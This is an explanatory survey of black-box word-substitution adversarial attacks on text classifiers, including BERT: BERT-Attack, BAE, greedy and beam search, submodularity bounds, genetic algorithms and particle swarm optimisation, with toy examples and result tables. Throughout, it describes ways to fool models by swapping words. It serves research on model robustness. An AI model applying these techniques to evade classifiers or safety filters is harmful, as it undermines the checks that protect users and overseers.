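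BERT-Attack also differs from TextFooler in how it ranks and replaces words. It ranks words by masking them and using the logit, the raw score that a network computes for a label before converting it into a probability. It changes only a set percentage of the words. It stops at the first candidate that flips the label, which saves queries but prevents it from choosing the most similar candidate that does so. For sentiment tasks, it uses a dictionary to remove antonyms from the candidates.

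BERT splits rare words into pieces and predicts replacements for each piece separately. For a word of t pieces with K predictions each, BERT-Attack forms all K^t combinations and keeps the K that BERT scores as most plausible. On Yelp, the attack reduced BERT's accuracy to 5.1%, compared with 7.1% when it skipped these words.

The table gives the results of both attacks against BERT as Li, Ma and colleagues report them. For SNLI, the attacks change the hypothesis.

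| Dataset | Accuracy before | TextFooler: accuracy after, words changed, queries | BERT-Attack: accuracy after, words changed, queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 90.9% | 13.6%, 6.1%, 1,134 | 11.4%, 4.4%, 454 |
| Yelp | 95.6% | 6.6%, 12.8%, 743 | 5.1%, 4.1%, 273 |
| AG News | 94.2% | 12.5%, 22.0%, 357 | 10.6%, 15.4%, 213 |
| Fake news | 97.8% | 19.3%, 11.7%, 4,403 | 15.5%, 1.1%, 1,558 |
| SNLI | 89.4% | 4.0%, 18.5%, 60 | 7.4%, 12.4%, 16 |

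BERT-Attack changed fewer words and used fewer queries on all five datasets, and left BERT with lower accuracy on all except SNLI. Li, Ma and colleagues expect a method that relies on context to suit very short texts like SNLI's less well. BERT-Attack used so few queries that ranking the words took up a large share of them, about 216 of 454 on IMDB.

Ranking the words was worth the extra queries in at least one test. On MultiNLI, a more varied dataset of sentence pairs, BERT-Attack reduced BERT's accuracy to 7.9% when it started with the most important words, 20.2% with a random order and 27.2% when it started with the least important.

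Li, Ma and colleagues admit that BERT sometimes suggests antonyms or unrelated words. One of their attacks changed "i highly recommend it" to "i inordinately recommend it", which changed the classifier's prediction from positive to negative. The new sentence is grammatical, and a reader would still take it as praise, though oddly worded.

BAE's results were more mixed. When it only replaced words, it was weaker than TextFooler against BERT on six of seven datasets. On MR, for example, it left BERT with 44.1% accuracy, compared with 30.7% for TextFooler. Against convolutional and recurrent networks, it did better than TextFooler in 13 of 14 comparisons. Garg and Ramakrishnan suggest that the words BERT proposes barely disturb a classifier built from BERT, because both start from the same parameters. That can't be the whole explanation, since BERT-Attack also takes its words from BERT and did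 well against BERT classifiers.

The filters may matter more. TextFooler left BERT with 30.7% accuracy on MR in Garg and Ramakrishnan's experiments and 11.5% in Jin and colleagues' own. The average similarity between original and changed texts was 0.90 in Garg and Ramakrishnan's experiments and 0.65 in Jin and colleagues', which suggests that Garg and Ramakrishnan used a much stricter similarity check. The 19-point difference in accuracy is larger than most of the differences between attacks in the table above.

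BAE can also insert words, for example turning "This film offers many delights and surprises" into "This lovely film platform offers many pleasant delights and surprises". Inserting and replacing at the same positions lowered BERT's accuracy on MR to 19.2%. For about 24% of MR texts, replacement alone failed, but the attack succeeded when it could choose between replacing and inserting at each position. Insertion enlarges the search space, so the gain is weak evidence of how good BERT is as a source of substitutes.

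### Comparing all positions at every step

TextFooler, BAE and BERT-Attack all choose the order in which to attack words before they try any substitutes. Full greedy search instead tries every allowed substitute at every position it has not yet changed, keeps the best replacement, and repeats the process on the new text. It needs no ranking because it measures the effect of each replacement directly.

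On the toy review, the first round tests six texts. Replacing "tedious" with "lengthy" gives the lowest probability of "negative", 0.690. The second round tests the four substitutes for the other two words, and replacing "dull" with "slow" lowers the probability to 0.475, which flips the label.

| | Deletion order | All positions |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 0.870 | 0.870 |
| First change | awful → lousy, 0.818 | tedious → lengthy, 0.690 |
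| Second change | dull → slow, 0.646 | dull → slow, 0.475 |
| Third change | tedious → lengthy, 0.378 | |
| Queries | 14 | 11 |

With the deletion order, the search wastes its first change on "awful", which has the weakest substitutes. PWWS makes the same two replacements as full greedy search but needs 15 queries, because it also masks each of the seven words.

Full greedy search usually takes far more queries than this example suggests. For a text of W words with up to T substitutes each, Yoo and colleagues put the worst case for ranked greedy search on the order of W · T queries, since it visits each word once and tries up to T substitutes. Full greedy search may need up to W rounds of up to W · T queries each, or on the order of W² · T in total. For a 152-word review with five substitutes per word, making ten changes takes 203 queries in ranked order, including 153 for the ranking, and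 7,376 queries with full greedy search.

On short texts, full greedy search can need fewer queries than greedy search in deletion order. Ranking by deletion takes one query per word, even for words that have no allowed substitute, while full greedy search tests only the allowed substitutes. If strict constraints leave just a handful of substitutes in the whole text, and one replacement flips the label, a single round of full greedy search would take fewer queries than the ranking. Against BERT on SNLI, with embedding-based substitutes and strict similarity checks, Yoo and colleagues counted 7 queries per successful attack for full greedy search and 22 for greedy search in deletion order. Visiting the words in random order took 5, so the ranking probably accounted for most of the 22. On Yelp reviews the comparison reversed, with 810 queries for full greedy search and 189 for the deletion order.

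### Revising a fixed order

A search can avoid the worst effects of a fixed order with less computation. In 2021, Yang, Liu and colleagues, in *Bigram and Unigram Based Text Attack via Adaptive Monotonic Heuristic Search*, pointed out that replacing the three top-ranked words may fail where replacing only the first and third would succeed. This can happen when the second replacement does not hurt the attack by itself but raises the model's confidence again after the first. A search that follows the ranking never tests the first and third replacements without the second.

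The monotonic heuristic search of Yang, Liu and colleagues first tries every substitute in the original text and keeps the best one for each word. If none flips the label, it combines the most effective replacement with each of the others in turn and keeps the best pair. It then tries adding each remaining replacement to that pair, keeps the best result, and repeats this until the label changes or the attack reaches its limit, which was 20 in their experiments. The search is "monotonic" because it never undoes a replacement. It is still greedy because it keeps only one text each round, although the researchers borrow the words "generation" and "population" from genetic algorithms.

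The search uses fewer queries because it fixes the substitute for each word at the start. After the first pass, each round takes one query per remaining word instead of one per remaining substitute. On the toy review, the first pass takes 7 queries, including the one for the original text. The search then combines "lengthy" with "slow" and with "lousy", so it needs at most 9 queries, compared with 11 for full greedy search. However, the best substitute for a word in the original text may no longer be the best one after other words have changed.

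To isolate the effect of the search, Yang and colleagues gave it the same WordNet substitutes and limit of 20 changes as PWWS. It succeeded more often than PWWS and changed fewer words in all seven combinations of dataset and network. Against a convolutional network on AG News, for example, it succeeded on 85.8% of texts with an average of 4.8 changes, while PWWS succeeded on 82.0% with 6.0 changes.

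Adding substitutes from HowNet then raised the success rate in the same setting to 92.8%, a bigger gain than the search had produced. A further version also replaced two-word phrases as units, such as "Olympic Games" with "Olympiad". This lowered the success rate slightly, to 91.8%, but avoided nonsense like "tall school" for "high school". All the targets were small convolutional or recurrent networks, so the results do not show how much revising the order helps against BERT.

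### Keeping several partial solutions

Full greedy search and monotonic heuristic search both keep only one text after each round, so they cannot go back if the best first change does not lead to a successful attack. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping the best b texts. In each round it tries every allowed replacement in all b texts, pools the results, and again keeps the best b. With b = 1, it is the same as full greedy search. HotFlip, the gradient-based attack from 2017, already used a beam.

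A beam helps most when two replacements flip the label only if they are made together. The classifier in the earlier example gives "negative" a probability of 0.95 if a review contains "dull" or "tedious", and 0.30 if it contains neither. Replacing only "dull" with "slow", or only "tedious" with "lengthy", has no effect. Suppose also that replacing "film" with "movie" always lowers the probability by 0.02, and that the attack may change two words.

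Full greedy search picks "movie" first because it gives the lowest probability, 0.93. Neither of the other replacements then lowers the probability further, and the attack is allowed only two changes. A beam of width two keeps the text with "movie" and one of the texts at 0.95, say the one with "slow". In the next round it also tries "lengthy" in that text, which lowers the probability to 0.30 and flips the label.

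TextFooler would fail here even with no limit on the number of changes. If a replacement does not flip the label, TextFooler keeps it only if the confidence falls, so it would leave "dull" and then "tedious" unchanged. The ranked search that Yoo and colleagues describe always keeps the best candidate at a position, even one that brings no gain, so it would replace "dull" with "slow" and then succeed by replacing "tedious", provided it had enough changes left.

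Beam search does not solve the problem in general. The useful half of a pair has to stay in the beam after the first round, and b other replacements that each lower the confidence slightly will push it out. A wider beam can hold more of these unpromising texts, but the number of queries grows with the width b, on the order of b · W² · T according to Yoo and colleagues.

The next table gives exact query counts for a 20-word sentence with five substitutes per word. The counts include the query for the original text and assume that each word can change only once and that no search flips the label before the end of its last round. They also assume that monotonic heuristic search reuses the scores from its first pass and that beam search queries repeated texts again.

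| Search | Queries for 3 changes | Queries for 20 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked by deletion | 36 | 121 |
| Monotonic heuristic search | 138 | 291 |
| Full greedy | 286 | 1,051 |
| Beam, b = 8 | 1,581 | 7,701 |

### Diminishing returns and the 63% guarantee

Greedy search would be safe if replacements never reinforced each other. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018) formalize this idea in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*. Their attacker wants the target model to give a particular wrong label and may change at most m words. For a set S of positions, f(S) is the highest output for that label that any combination of substitutes at those positions can produce. The attacker wants the set of at most m positions with the largest f. Lei and colleagues prove that finding this set is NP-hard in general, so no known efficient method always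 solves the problem exactly.

The function f is submodular if it has diminishing returns. Whenever A is a subset of B, and i is a position outside B,

f(A ∪ {i}) − f(A) ≥ f(B ∪ {i}) − f(B).

In words, the rule is that being allowed to change one more position helps at least as much early in the attack as late. The pair "dull" and "tedious" breaks this rule, because replacing the second word gains nothing at first but gains 0.65 after the first word has been replaced.

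If f is submodular, a 1978 result by Nemhauser and colleagues guarantees that greedy search does reasonably well. Suppose the best m positions give a value f*, and the search currently stands some distance below it. Adding all m of those positions to the current set would close the whole gap, since extra positions never lower f. With diminishing returns, their separate gains must add up to at least the gap, so at least one of them closes 1/m of it. Greedy search takes the best position available, so it also closes at least 1/m of the remaining gap at each step. After m steps, the share still open is at most

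(1 − 1/m)^m < 1/e ≈ 0.368.

Greedy search therefore achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the greatest possible increase. The guarantee is slightly higher for small m, at 75% for two changes and 70% for three.

Greedy search can achieve 63% of the best possible increase without flipping the label. Suppose the wrong label starts at a probability of 0.13 and the best possible attack would raise it to 0.70. Greedy search could stop at 0.49, which meets the guarantee but is just too low to flip the label.

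The guarantee also requires the search to compare all positions at every step, so it does not apply to TextFooler, which visits positions in a fixed order. It does not strictly apply to ordinary full greedy search either, because f(S) is defined by the best combination of substitutes at all the chosen positions, and ordinary search keeps its earlier substitutes unchanged.

Lei and colleagues present two kinds of classifier as submodular. One is a simplified convolutional network, which scores short windows of words with a set of filters and keeps the highest score from each filter. They assume that the windows do not overlap, that the weights on the filters' outputs are never negative, and that no allowed substitute lowers any filter's response. They also leave out the final softmax, which turns the outputs into probabilities.

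As printed, the theorem seems to need a further restriction. Suppose one window has a score of 5 and another has a score of 0, and the second window contains two words whose substitutes each add 3. Either replacement alone leaves the highest score at 5, but both together raise it to 6. The example meets all the stated conditions, yet the second replacement raises the highest score by more than the first. This particular problem cannot arise if each window contains only one word.

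The other classifier is a recurrent network whose memory is a single number. The weights that carry this number forward and turn it into the output must be positive. The activation function applied at each step must be non-decreasing and concave, meaning that its slope never increases as its input grows. Concavity rules out ReLU, one of the most common activation functions, and allows tanh and the logistic function only where their inputs stay above zero. Recurrent networks in practice also store hundreds of numbers.

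Leaving out the softmax matters even for a classifier with no interactions between words. In the toy review, replacing "dull" with "slow" lowers the probability of "negative" by 0.139 in the original text, and by 0.215 once "lengthy" has replaced "tedious". Returns increase because the logistic curve is steeper there. The logit falls by 0.9 in both cases, so the effects of the replacements add up on that scale, and full greedy search finds the best set of any given size.

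No comparable theorem covers transformers such as BERT. A transformer builds its representation of each word from all the other words, over many layers and with positive and negative weights, so replacing one word can strengthen, weaken or reverse the effect of replacing another. None of Lei and colleagues' conditions prevents this in BERT. The probabilities an attacker sees have also passed through a softmax.

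Their own experiments suggest that greedy search can be far from optimal even on a full convolutional network without the simplifications. They compared a search that changes one word at a time, guided by the output score, with a method that uses gradients to pick up to five promising words and tests their replacements in combination. When the attacks could change 20% of the words, the one-word search succeeded on 28.4% of news articles and the combined search on 45.4%. On spam filtering, the success rates were 24.9% and 45.3%. The one-word search therefore missed many adversarial examples that were within the allowed number of changes.

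Yoo and colleagues are more optimistic about transformers. They suggest that attacks on transformers may be approximately submodular, because full greedy search did nearly as well in their benchmark as searches that used far more computation. They leave the question to future work. The small gap is weak evidence, since the larger searches may miss the same examples as greedy search.

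## Genetic algorithms

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of changed texts, including some of the weaker ones, and makes new texts by mixing pairs of old ones. This can combine useful changes that the search found in different texts. Greedy search builds up only one changed text, and beam search keeps only the best few partial solutions.

### Selection, crossover and mutation

Genetic algorithms take their vocabulary from evolution. The population at each step is called a generation, and each member has a fitness score that measures how close it is to solving the problem. Three operations produce the next generation. Selection draws pairs of members as parents, favouring the fitter ones. Crossover builds a child from parts of both parents. Mutation then randomly changes the child, introducing material that neither parent had.

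In the 2018 attack by Alzantot and colleagues, each member of the population is the original text with some words replaced. Its fitness is the probability the target model assigns to the label the attacker wants. With two labels, this equals 1 − F_y(x′), the same score that greedy search maximises.

A routine called Perturb performs the mutations, replacing one word each time.

1. It picks a word at random, with a probability proportional to the number of neighbours the word has within a distance of 0.5 in the counter-fitted embeddings. A word with eight neighbours comes up four times as often as a word with two. Common articles and prepositions never come up.
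2. It collects the word's eight nearest neighbours, leaving out any that are further away than 0.5.
3. It ranks these with a language model by how well they fit the surrounding words, and keeps the top four.
4. It queries the target model with each of the four in place and keeps the one that gives the wanted label the highest probability.

The attack starts by running Perturb 60 times on the original text, which gives 60 members with one change each. If the fittest member has the target label, the attack ends. Otherwise it copies that member unchanged into the next generation, so the best fitness never falls, and fills the other 59 places with children. For each child, it draws two parents with probabilities proportional to their fitness, takes each word at random from one of them, and runs Perturb on the result. The attack fails if it has not succeeded after 20 generations.

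### One crossover on the toy review

Perturb can turn "A dull, tedious film with awful pacing" into only three texts, because it always keeps the best substitute for the word it picks. Replacing "tedious" with "lengthy" gives a fitness of 0.310, replacing "dull" with "slow" gives 0.269, and replacing "awful" with "lousy" gives 0.182. If the three texts are equally common in the population, "lengthy" texts make up 41% of the parents, "slow" texts 35% and "lousy" texts 24%.

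Suppose the attack draws a "lengthy" text and a "slow" text. The parents differ at two positions, so four children are possible.

| Child | Chance | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| A slow, lengthy film with awful pacing | 1/4 | 0.525 |
| A dull, lengthy film with awful pacing | 1/4 | 0.310 |
| A slow, tedious film with awful pacing | 1/4 | 0.269 |
| A dull, tedious film with awful pacing | 1/4 | 0.130 |

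The first child flips the label. The last is the original review, so crossover can also lose everything the parents had gained.

Perturb can then add the missing change to a child that has only one of the two. A child with only "lengthy" also gets "slow" if Perturb picks "dull", which has a probability of 1/3, and a child with only "slow" gets "lengthy" with the same probability. This raises the probability of a flipped label from 1/4 to 5/12. But the attack does not query a child until it reaches Perturb, so a child that already has both changes may also receive "lousy" unnecessarily.

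### Searching without a ranking

The attack uses no word-importance ranking. Perturb takes into account how many neighbours a word has, but not whether the word affects the classifier's output. Importance influences the search only later, through selection. Replacing a word that has no effect on the output does not change the fitness, so the resulting text has fewer children than a text with a useful change.

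This is a slow way to find the important words, but it can find words that matter only together. In the earlier classifier example, replacing "dull" or "tedious" helps only if the attack replaces both, and greedy search starts with "movie" instead. Suppose a first generation contains 20 texts with "slow", 20 with "lengthy" and 20 with "movie", at fitnesses of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.07. A child has one "slow" parent and one "lengthy" parent about 17% of the time, and inherits both changes in a quarter of those cases. There is about a 93% chance that at least one of the 59 children inherits both changes, even before Perturb runs.

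The calculation assumes that Perturb keeps a replacement that brings no gain. The steps that Alzantot and colleagues list imply that it does. However, *Natural Language Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Word Level* (Wang, Jin and He, 2019) describes Perturb as accepting only replacements that lower the model's confidence in the correct label. Under that rule, neither half of the pair would enter the population, and the genetic attack would miss the pair, as TextFooler does.

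### Queries and the 2018 results

With these settings, each call to Perturb uses up to four queries, so the first generation takes up to 240 and each later one up to 236. The first generation and 20 later ones together take at most 4,960 queries if the attack reuses Perturb's scores as fitness values, and at most 6,160 if it queries every member again.

The genetic attack's query limit does not depend on the length of the text. Full greedy search would need 5,581 queries to make 15 changes in a review with 100 replaceable words and four substitutes for each, so on long texts the genetic attack needs no more queries than full greedy search. Greedy search in ranked order needs far fewer. TextFooler averaged 1,134 queries on IMDB reviews that were about twice as long.

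Alzantot and colleagues attacked 1,000 IMDB reviews and 500 SNLI pairs. The sentiment classifier was an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, with 128 units. The attack succeeded on 97% of the reviews and changed 14.7% of the words on average. On SNLI, it succeeded on 70% of the pairs and changed 23% of the words in the hypothesis. The SNLI network was small and added up the word vectors of each sentence, so word order did not affect its predictions.

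A baseline tested whether the population helped by applying Perturb repeatedly to a single text. It succeeded on only 52% of the reviews and changed 19% of the words. The genetic algorithm did much better, but it may use thousands of queries, while the single-text search uses about 80 to make at most 20 changes in a 100-word review. A fairer test would have restarted the single-text search until it had used as many queries as the genetic algorithm. The baseline was also weaker than full greedy search, because it picked positions at random instead of comparing them.

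The single-text search never succeeded on SNLI, where the attack could change at most 25% of the words, or two in a nine-word hypothesis. This is surprising, because changing one word, "runner" to "racer", was enough in Alzantot and colleagues' example. Perturb should sometimes find such a replacement on its first try.

### Lost diversity and broken constraints

Crossover is useful only while the parents differ, and on short texts they may never differ much. A hypothesis with five replaceable words gives at most five different texts in the first generation, so most of the 60 members are duplicates. On longer texts, selection gradually makes the members alike, since the children of the fittest replace the rest. Once nearly all members share the same changes, mixing two of them produces another copy, and further progress comes only from mutation.

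The selection rule affects how fast this happens. TextAttack's version of the attack puts the fitness scores through a softmax with a temperature of 0.3 before drawing parents. The temperature controls how strongly the draw favours fitter members. Suppose the target model gives the correct label a very high probability, and two members have fitnesses of 0.001 and 0.010. A standard softmax at that temperature selects the fitter one only about 3% more often, whereas selection in direct proportion to fitness would select it ten times as often. The softmax preserves diversity, but it also makes early selection against a confident model close to random.

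Crossover can also produce a text that violates the constraints even though both parents satisfy them. If an attack may change at most four words, and each parent has three changes at different positions, the child has five or six changes 11% of the time. Two replacements that each fit the original sentence may clash with each other, or together push the sentence similarity below the minimum. TextAttack checks every child against the constraints and repeats a failed crossover up to 20 times. If no attempt works, it uses one of the parents. Under strict constraints this may happen often, and the population then fills up with copies of the parents.

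### Replacing a word once or several times

Two papers from 2019 revised the attack in opposite directions. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) objected that Alzantot and colleagues' attack looks up the neighbours of the current word, so the meaning can drift if it replaces the same position several times. A test they ran for another reason gives an idea of how far. To see whether a model could treat neighbouring words as the same word, they grouped words with their neighbours, their neighbours' neighbours, and so on. Of 50,000 words, 19,122 ended up in a single group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

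Jia and colleagues' version draws up the list of allowed substitutes from the original text and lets the attack replace each word only once, so the language model doesn't have to rescore the candidates in every generation. They also chose a faster language model that could take in more context. With a population of 60 and 40 generations, the attack cut the accuracy of a convolutional network on IMDB from 89% to 7.9%. It was still slow, taking more than three hours on 1,000 reviews.

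The same paper provides a rare check on how many adversarial examples a genetic search misses. Jia and colleagues trained networks for which they could prove that no allowed combination of substitutes would change the label of certain texts. For one such network, they proved this for 74.2% of the reviews, and accuracy under the genetic attack was 75.0%, so the attack missed adversarial examples in at most 0.8% of the reviews. But this network was easy to search, since the attack either succeeded after changing a couple of words or not at all. For an ordinary convolutional network, they could prove it for only 0.1% of the reviews, so the number of missed examples is unknown.

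Wang and colleagues' improved genetic algorithm can replace the same position repeatedly and can also restore the original word. If an attack can replace each position only once, a poor early choice is permanent, and the search can get stuck at a local optimum, a text that no single further change improves. The revised paper, *Natural Language Adversarial Attack and Defense in Word Level*, allows at most five replacements per position, which is supposed to guarantee that the final word is still a synonym of the original. Jia and colleagues' group of 19,122 words makes that doubtful, since each step to a new neighbour can move further from the original meaning.

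The improved algorithm also creates its first generation by replacing each word in turn, so it tests every position. For crossover, it cuts both parents at the same random point and joins the beginning of one to the end of the other. Wang and colleagues chose this because it resembles biological crossover more closely, but it is worse at combining changes that are close together. In the toy review, "dull" and "tedious" are the second and third words. A child gets both "slow" and "lengthy" only if its beginning comes from the "slow" parent and the cut falls between the two words. The probability of this is 1 in 14, compared with 1 in 4 when the child takes each word from either parent at random.

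Wang and colleagues' improved genetic algorithm did better than Alzantot and colleagues' attack in Wang and colleagues' experiments. On IMDB, it reduced the accuracy of all three networks to 0.9%, while the earlier attack reduced it to 7.1%, 2.6% and 1.8%. It also changed fewer words, for example 5.3% instead of 10.0% against an LSTM. Each test used only 200 texts, so the smallest difference in accuracy amounts to about two reviews. Wang and colleagues changed the starting population, the mutation and the crossover all at once, so we can't tell from the results which change helped.

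### Fitness with several objectives

In the attacks so far, fitness depends only on the target model's response, and the constraints alone protect the meaning. Mathai, Khare and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks On Text Classifiers Using Multi-Objective Genetic Optimization Guided*, made similarity to the original part of the fitness. Each text gets three scores, which measure the change in the model's confidence, the overlap with the original text word for word, and the similarity of the two sentence vectors. For a text of W words with m replacements, the overlap is

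(W − m) / (W + m).

The seven-word toy review therefore scores 0.75 with one replacement and 0.56 with two.

One text beats another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. The attack uses NSGA-II, a standard algorithm that favours texts no other text beats and, among those, the ones whose scores differ most from the rest. On the first two scores alone, the review with "lengthy" (0.180 and 0.75) beats the one with "lousy" (0.052 and 0.75). The review with "lengthy" neither beats nor loses to the one with both "slow" and "lengthy" (0.395 and 0.56), so both stay in the population. This keeps the population diverse, but some of the effort goes into lightly changed texts that are far from flipping the label.

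The attack succeeded on an average of 65.7% of texts from SST, a set of film-review sentences, and 36.5% of IMDB reviews across three recurrent networks. Mathai and colleagues report this as a large improvement on DeepWordBug, the misspelling attack by Gao and colleagues. The lower success rate on IMDB may be partly due to the formula for the first score, which, as printed, uses the absolute change in confidence. A replacement that raises the model's confidence in the correct label therefore scores the same as one that lowers it by the same amount.

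### Restoring words after a greedy attack

A fitness function based only on confidence doesn't penalize unnecessary changes. Greedy attacks can leave them in too. TextFooler turned the toy review into "A slow, lengthy film with lousy pacing", but if "lousy" is changed back to "awful", the score for "negative" is 0.475, so the label stays flipped with one fewer change.

TAMPERS, introduced by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Textual Adversaries with Minimal Perturbation*, combines the two kinds of search to remove such leftovers. It first tries up to 50 substitutes for each content word and ranks the words by the largest fall in confidence that any substitute causes. It then replaces words in that order until the label flips. Next, it restores the lowest-ranked of the replaced words and runs a genetic algorithm with only ten members on the remaining positions, looking for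 another combination that still fools the model. If it finds one, it restores the next word. It stops at the first failure, so it never tests whether it could have restored a different word instead. (*Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020), whose genetic attack needs only labels, also restores words before its main search.)

TAMPERS reduced BERT's accuracy on IMDB to 0.3% and changed 2.3% of the words. In the same experiments, TextFooler reduced it to 0.8% and changed 8.7%. Zhao and colleagues also ran Alzantot and colleagues' attack on 250 MR sentences that BERT had classified correctly.

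| | Alzantot's genetic attack | TAMPERS |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 68.3% | 89.7% |
| Words changed | 14.5% | 8.3% |
| Sentence similarity | 86.5% | 85.9% |
| Seconds per text | 133.9 | 10.6 |

The difference in running time was even larger on IMDB, where the genetic attack took 2,477 seconds per review and TAMPERS took 98. Limiting the genetic search to a few positions clearly saves time. The higher success rate of TAMPERS is harder to interpret, because it takes its substitutes from WordNet and HowNet and has many more to choose from than the genetic attack.

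Although TAMPERS changed far fewer words, its sentence similarity was slightly lower, so the individual replacements were probably further from the original meaning. In one review it changed only one word, but turned "a good film" into "a harmless film". TAMPERS also needs many queries, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, because the genetic search restarts every time the attack restores a word.

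### A genetic attack from 2026

Researchers still develop genetic attacks on small classifiers. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) presents GAversary, which picks a word at random and uses the embeddings of up to four words on either side to find replacements that fit the context. It then chooses the candidate that changes the prediction most. Each member of the first generation receives up to five changes instead of one.

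On MR, GAversary lowered BERT's accuracy from 84.2% to 19.5%, while BAE, the BERT-based greedy attack, lowered it to 36.5%. GAversary changed 20.7% of the words and used 133 queries per text, compared with 13.7% and 63 for BAE. It was much less effective on the longer AG News texts, where BERT kept 73.2% accuracy. GAversary also has no part-of-speech or similarity constraint, which gives it an advantage over BAE unrelated to the search. One of its outputs is "crying cascade over per screen effortlessly", where "per" has replaced "the", although the attack is supposed to skip stop words.

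The query counts raise doubts about how much crossover contributed. Singh and colleagues give the population size as 20 in their table of settings and 60 in the main text. Even with 20 members, mutating each one five times takes 100 mutations before the first crossover, and each mutation needs at least one query to compare its candidates. Yet the attack averaged only 92 queries per text against a convolutional network and 89 against an LSTM. Unless the count leaves out many repeated texts, a large share of these attacks must have ended before the first crossover, so their success came from the random changes and the choice of substitutes.

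## Particle swarm optimisation

Like a genetic algorithm, particle swarm optimisation improves many candidate texts at once. But it keeps the same members of the population for the whole search, whereas a genetic algorithm replaces nearly all of them with children in every generation. Each member moves from text to text, drawn towards the best text it has found and the best that any member has found.

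### The continuous algorithm

James Kennedy and Russell Eberhart published particle swarm optimisation in 1995, taking the idea from flocks of birds. They designed it for problems whose solutions are lists of numbers. The population is called a swarm and its members are called particles. A particle's position is its current solution, and its velocity determines how far it moves in each dimension. The search also stores the best position each particle has reached (its individual best) and the best position any particle has reached (the global best).

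In dimension d, let x be a particle's position, v its velocity, p its individual best and g the global best. Each iteration computes

v_d ← ωv_d + c₁r₁(p_d − x_d) + c₂r₂(g_d − x_d),

x_d ← x_d + v_d.

The inertia weight ω sets how much of the old velocity the particle keeps. The constants c₁ and c₂ set the strength of the pull towards the individual best and the global best respectively, and r₁ and r₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose a particle is at 2 with velocity 1, its individual best is 3 and the global best is 6. With ω = 0.5, c₁ = c₂ = 2, r₁ = 0.5 and r₂ = 0.25, the new velocity is 0.5 + 1 + 2 = 3.5, and the particle moves to 5.5.

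### Sentences as positions

The formula subtracts one position from another, which makes no sense for words. Zang and colleagues adapted it for SememePSO, drawing partly on a binary version that Kennedy and Eberhart published in 1997. In SememePSO, a position is a whole sentence, and each dimension holds one word, either the original or one of its substitutes. A word's velocity governs the probability that it changes. A position's score is the probability that the target model assigns to the wrong label the attacker wants.

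Each particle starts as the original text with one randomly chosen word replaced, so that the search begins close to the original. Its velocities start at random values between −1 and 1. The search ends as soon as any particle gets the wanted label. Otherwise it updates every velocity:

v_d ← ωv_d + (1 − ω)[I(p_d, x_d) + I(g_d, x_d)],

where I(a, b) is 1 if the two words are the same and −1 if they differ. The inertia falls steadily over the search. In iteration t of at most t_max, it is

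ω = 0.8 − 0.6 · t/t_max.

The particle then moves in two steps. With probability P_i it moves towards its individual best. If it does, each word changes to the corresponding word of that text with probability sigmoid(v_d) = 1/(1 + e^−v_d). With probability P_g it then moves towards the global best in the same way. The two movement probabilities are

P_i = 0.8 − 0.6 · t/t_max and P_g = 0.2 + 0.6 · t/t_max.

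Early on, particles mostly explore around their own best texts. Later they gather around the best text of the whole swarm.

In the toy review, suppose a particle has replaced "dull" with "slow", while the global best has replaced "tedious" with "lengthy". At the start, every particle's individual best is its current text, so only the global best can move it. Both words match the individual best and differ from the global best, so the two indicators cancel. With an inertia of 0.8 and a velocity of 0.2, each word gets a new velocity of 0.16, which gives it a 0.54 probability of changing to the global best's word if the particle moves. The particle then has a 25% chance of keeping "slow" and gaining "lengthy", which flips the label. It has a 29% chance of becoming a copy of the global best and a 25% chance of returning to the original review.

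The move resembles the genetic algorithm's crossover, with the best text found so far always used as one parent. But P_g is only 0.2 at the start, so this particle has about a 5% chance overall of combining the two changes by moving.

Finally, a particle may mutate, meaning that one more of its words changes. If m of its W words already differ from the original, the probability is

P_m = max(0, 1 − k · m/W), with k = 2.

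In a 20-word sentence, a particle mutates with probability 0.9 if one word has changed and 0.5 if five have. Mutation stops once half the words have changed, but SememePSO already discards any text with more than 25% of its words changed.

### A puzzle about the sign

Later in the search, a particle may have moved away from its own best text, and a word can differ from both bests. With an inertia of 0.8 and a velocity of 0.2, the new velocity of such a word is

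0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × (−1 − 1) = −0.24,

and its probability of changing is 0.44. A word that agrees with both bests gets 0.56 and a probability of 0.64. This is the wrong way round. Changing a word to the word it already is has no effect, so the velocity matters only where the texts differ, and there the printed formula makes the particle less likely to follow the better text. If the word keeps differing from both bests, its velocity approaches −2 and the probability falls to about 0.12.

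Later papers differ on the sign. Xiao, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *LEAP*, keep it as printed. Huang and Chen (2024), in *Chain Association-based Attacking and Shielding Natural Language Processing Systems*, reverse it, using −1 for a match and 1 for a difference. They explain that a velocity should fall when the particle is at the global best and rise when it is at neither best.

TextAttack's reimplementation of the search also reverses the sign. Its comparison function returns −3 for a match and 3 for a difference. If the rest of the update follows the printed formula, the differing word gets a velocity of 1.36 and a probability of 0.80, and the agreeing word gets a velocity of −1.04 and a probability of 0.26.

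However, another part of the code seems to cancel the correction. The function that carries out a move takes a starting text and a destination text, and copies each word of the destination with the computed probability. A user report on GitHub quotes lines that pass the best text as the start and the particle as the destination, and points out that this order does not match the function. The move then starts from the best text and restores each of the particle's differing words with a probability of 0.80, which leaves a 0.20 chance that the particle takes the best text's word.

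Zang and colleagues describe sigmoid(v_d) as the probability that a word changes, but the printed formula would make sense if it were the probability that the word stays the same. Their paper therefore contains either a sign error or a wrong description.

The velocity limit also differs. TextAttack's *Search Methods API Reference* quotes a passage from "the original paper" that sets the limit at 3, so that the probability of a change lies between 0.047 and 0.953. Zang and colleagues' paper sets it at 1, which gives a range of 0.27 to 0.73. The quotation may come from an earlier version of the paper. In Zang and colleagues' paper, the limit applies only to the starting velocities, and later ones can approach 2 or −2.

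The attack can still succeed. Even at a probability of 0.12, particles drift towards the better texts, and slow convergence may help keep them different from one another. But at such a low probability it is unclear how much the movement contributes, because a particle can also improve through mutation alone.

### Why an iteration is expensive

Zang and colleagues describe mutation as replacing a random word. If mutation requires no queries of its own, the search needs one query per particle in each iteration. With 60 particles, the starting positions and 20 iterations would take at most 1,260 queries.

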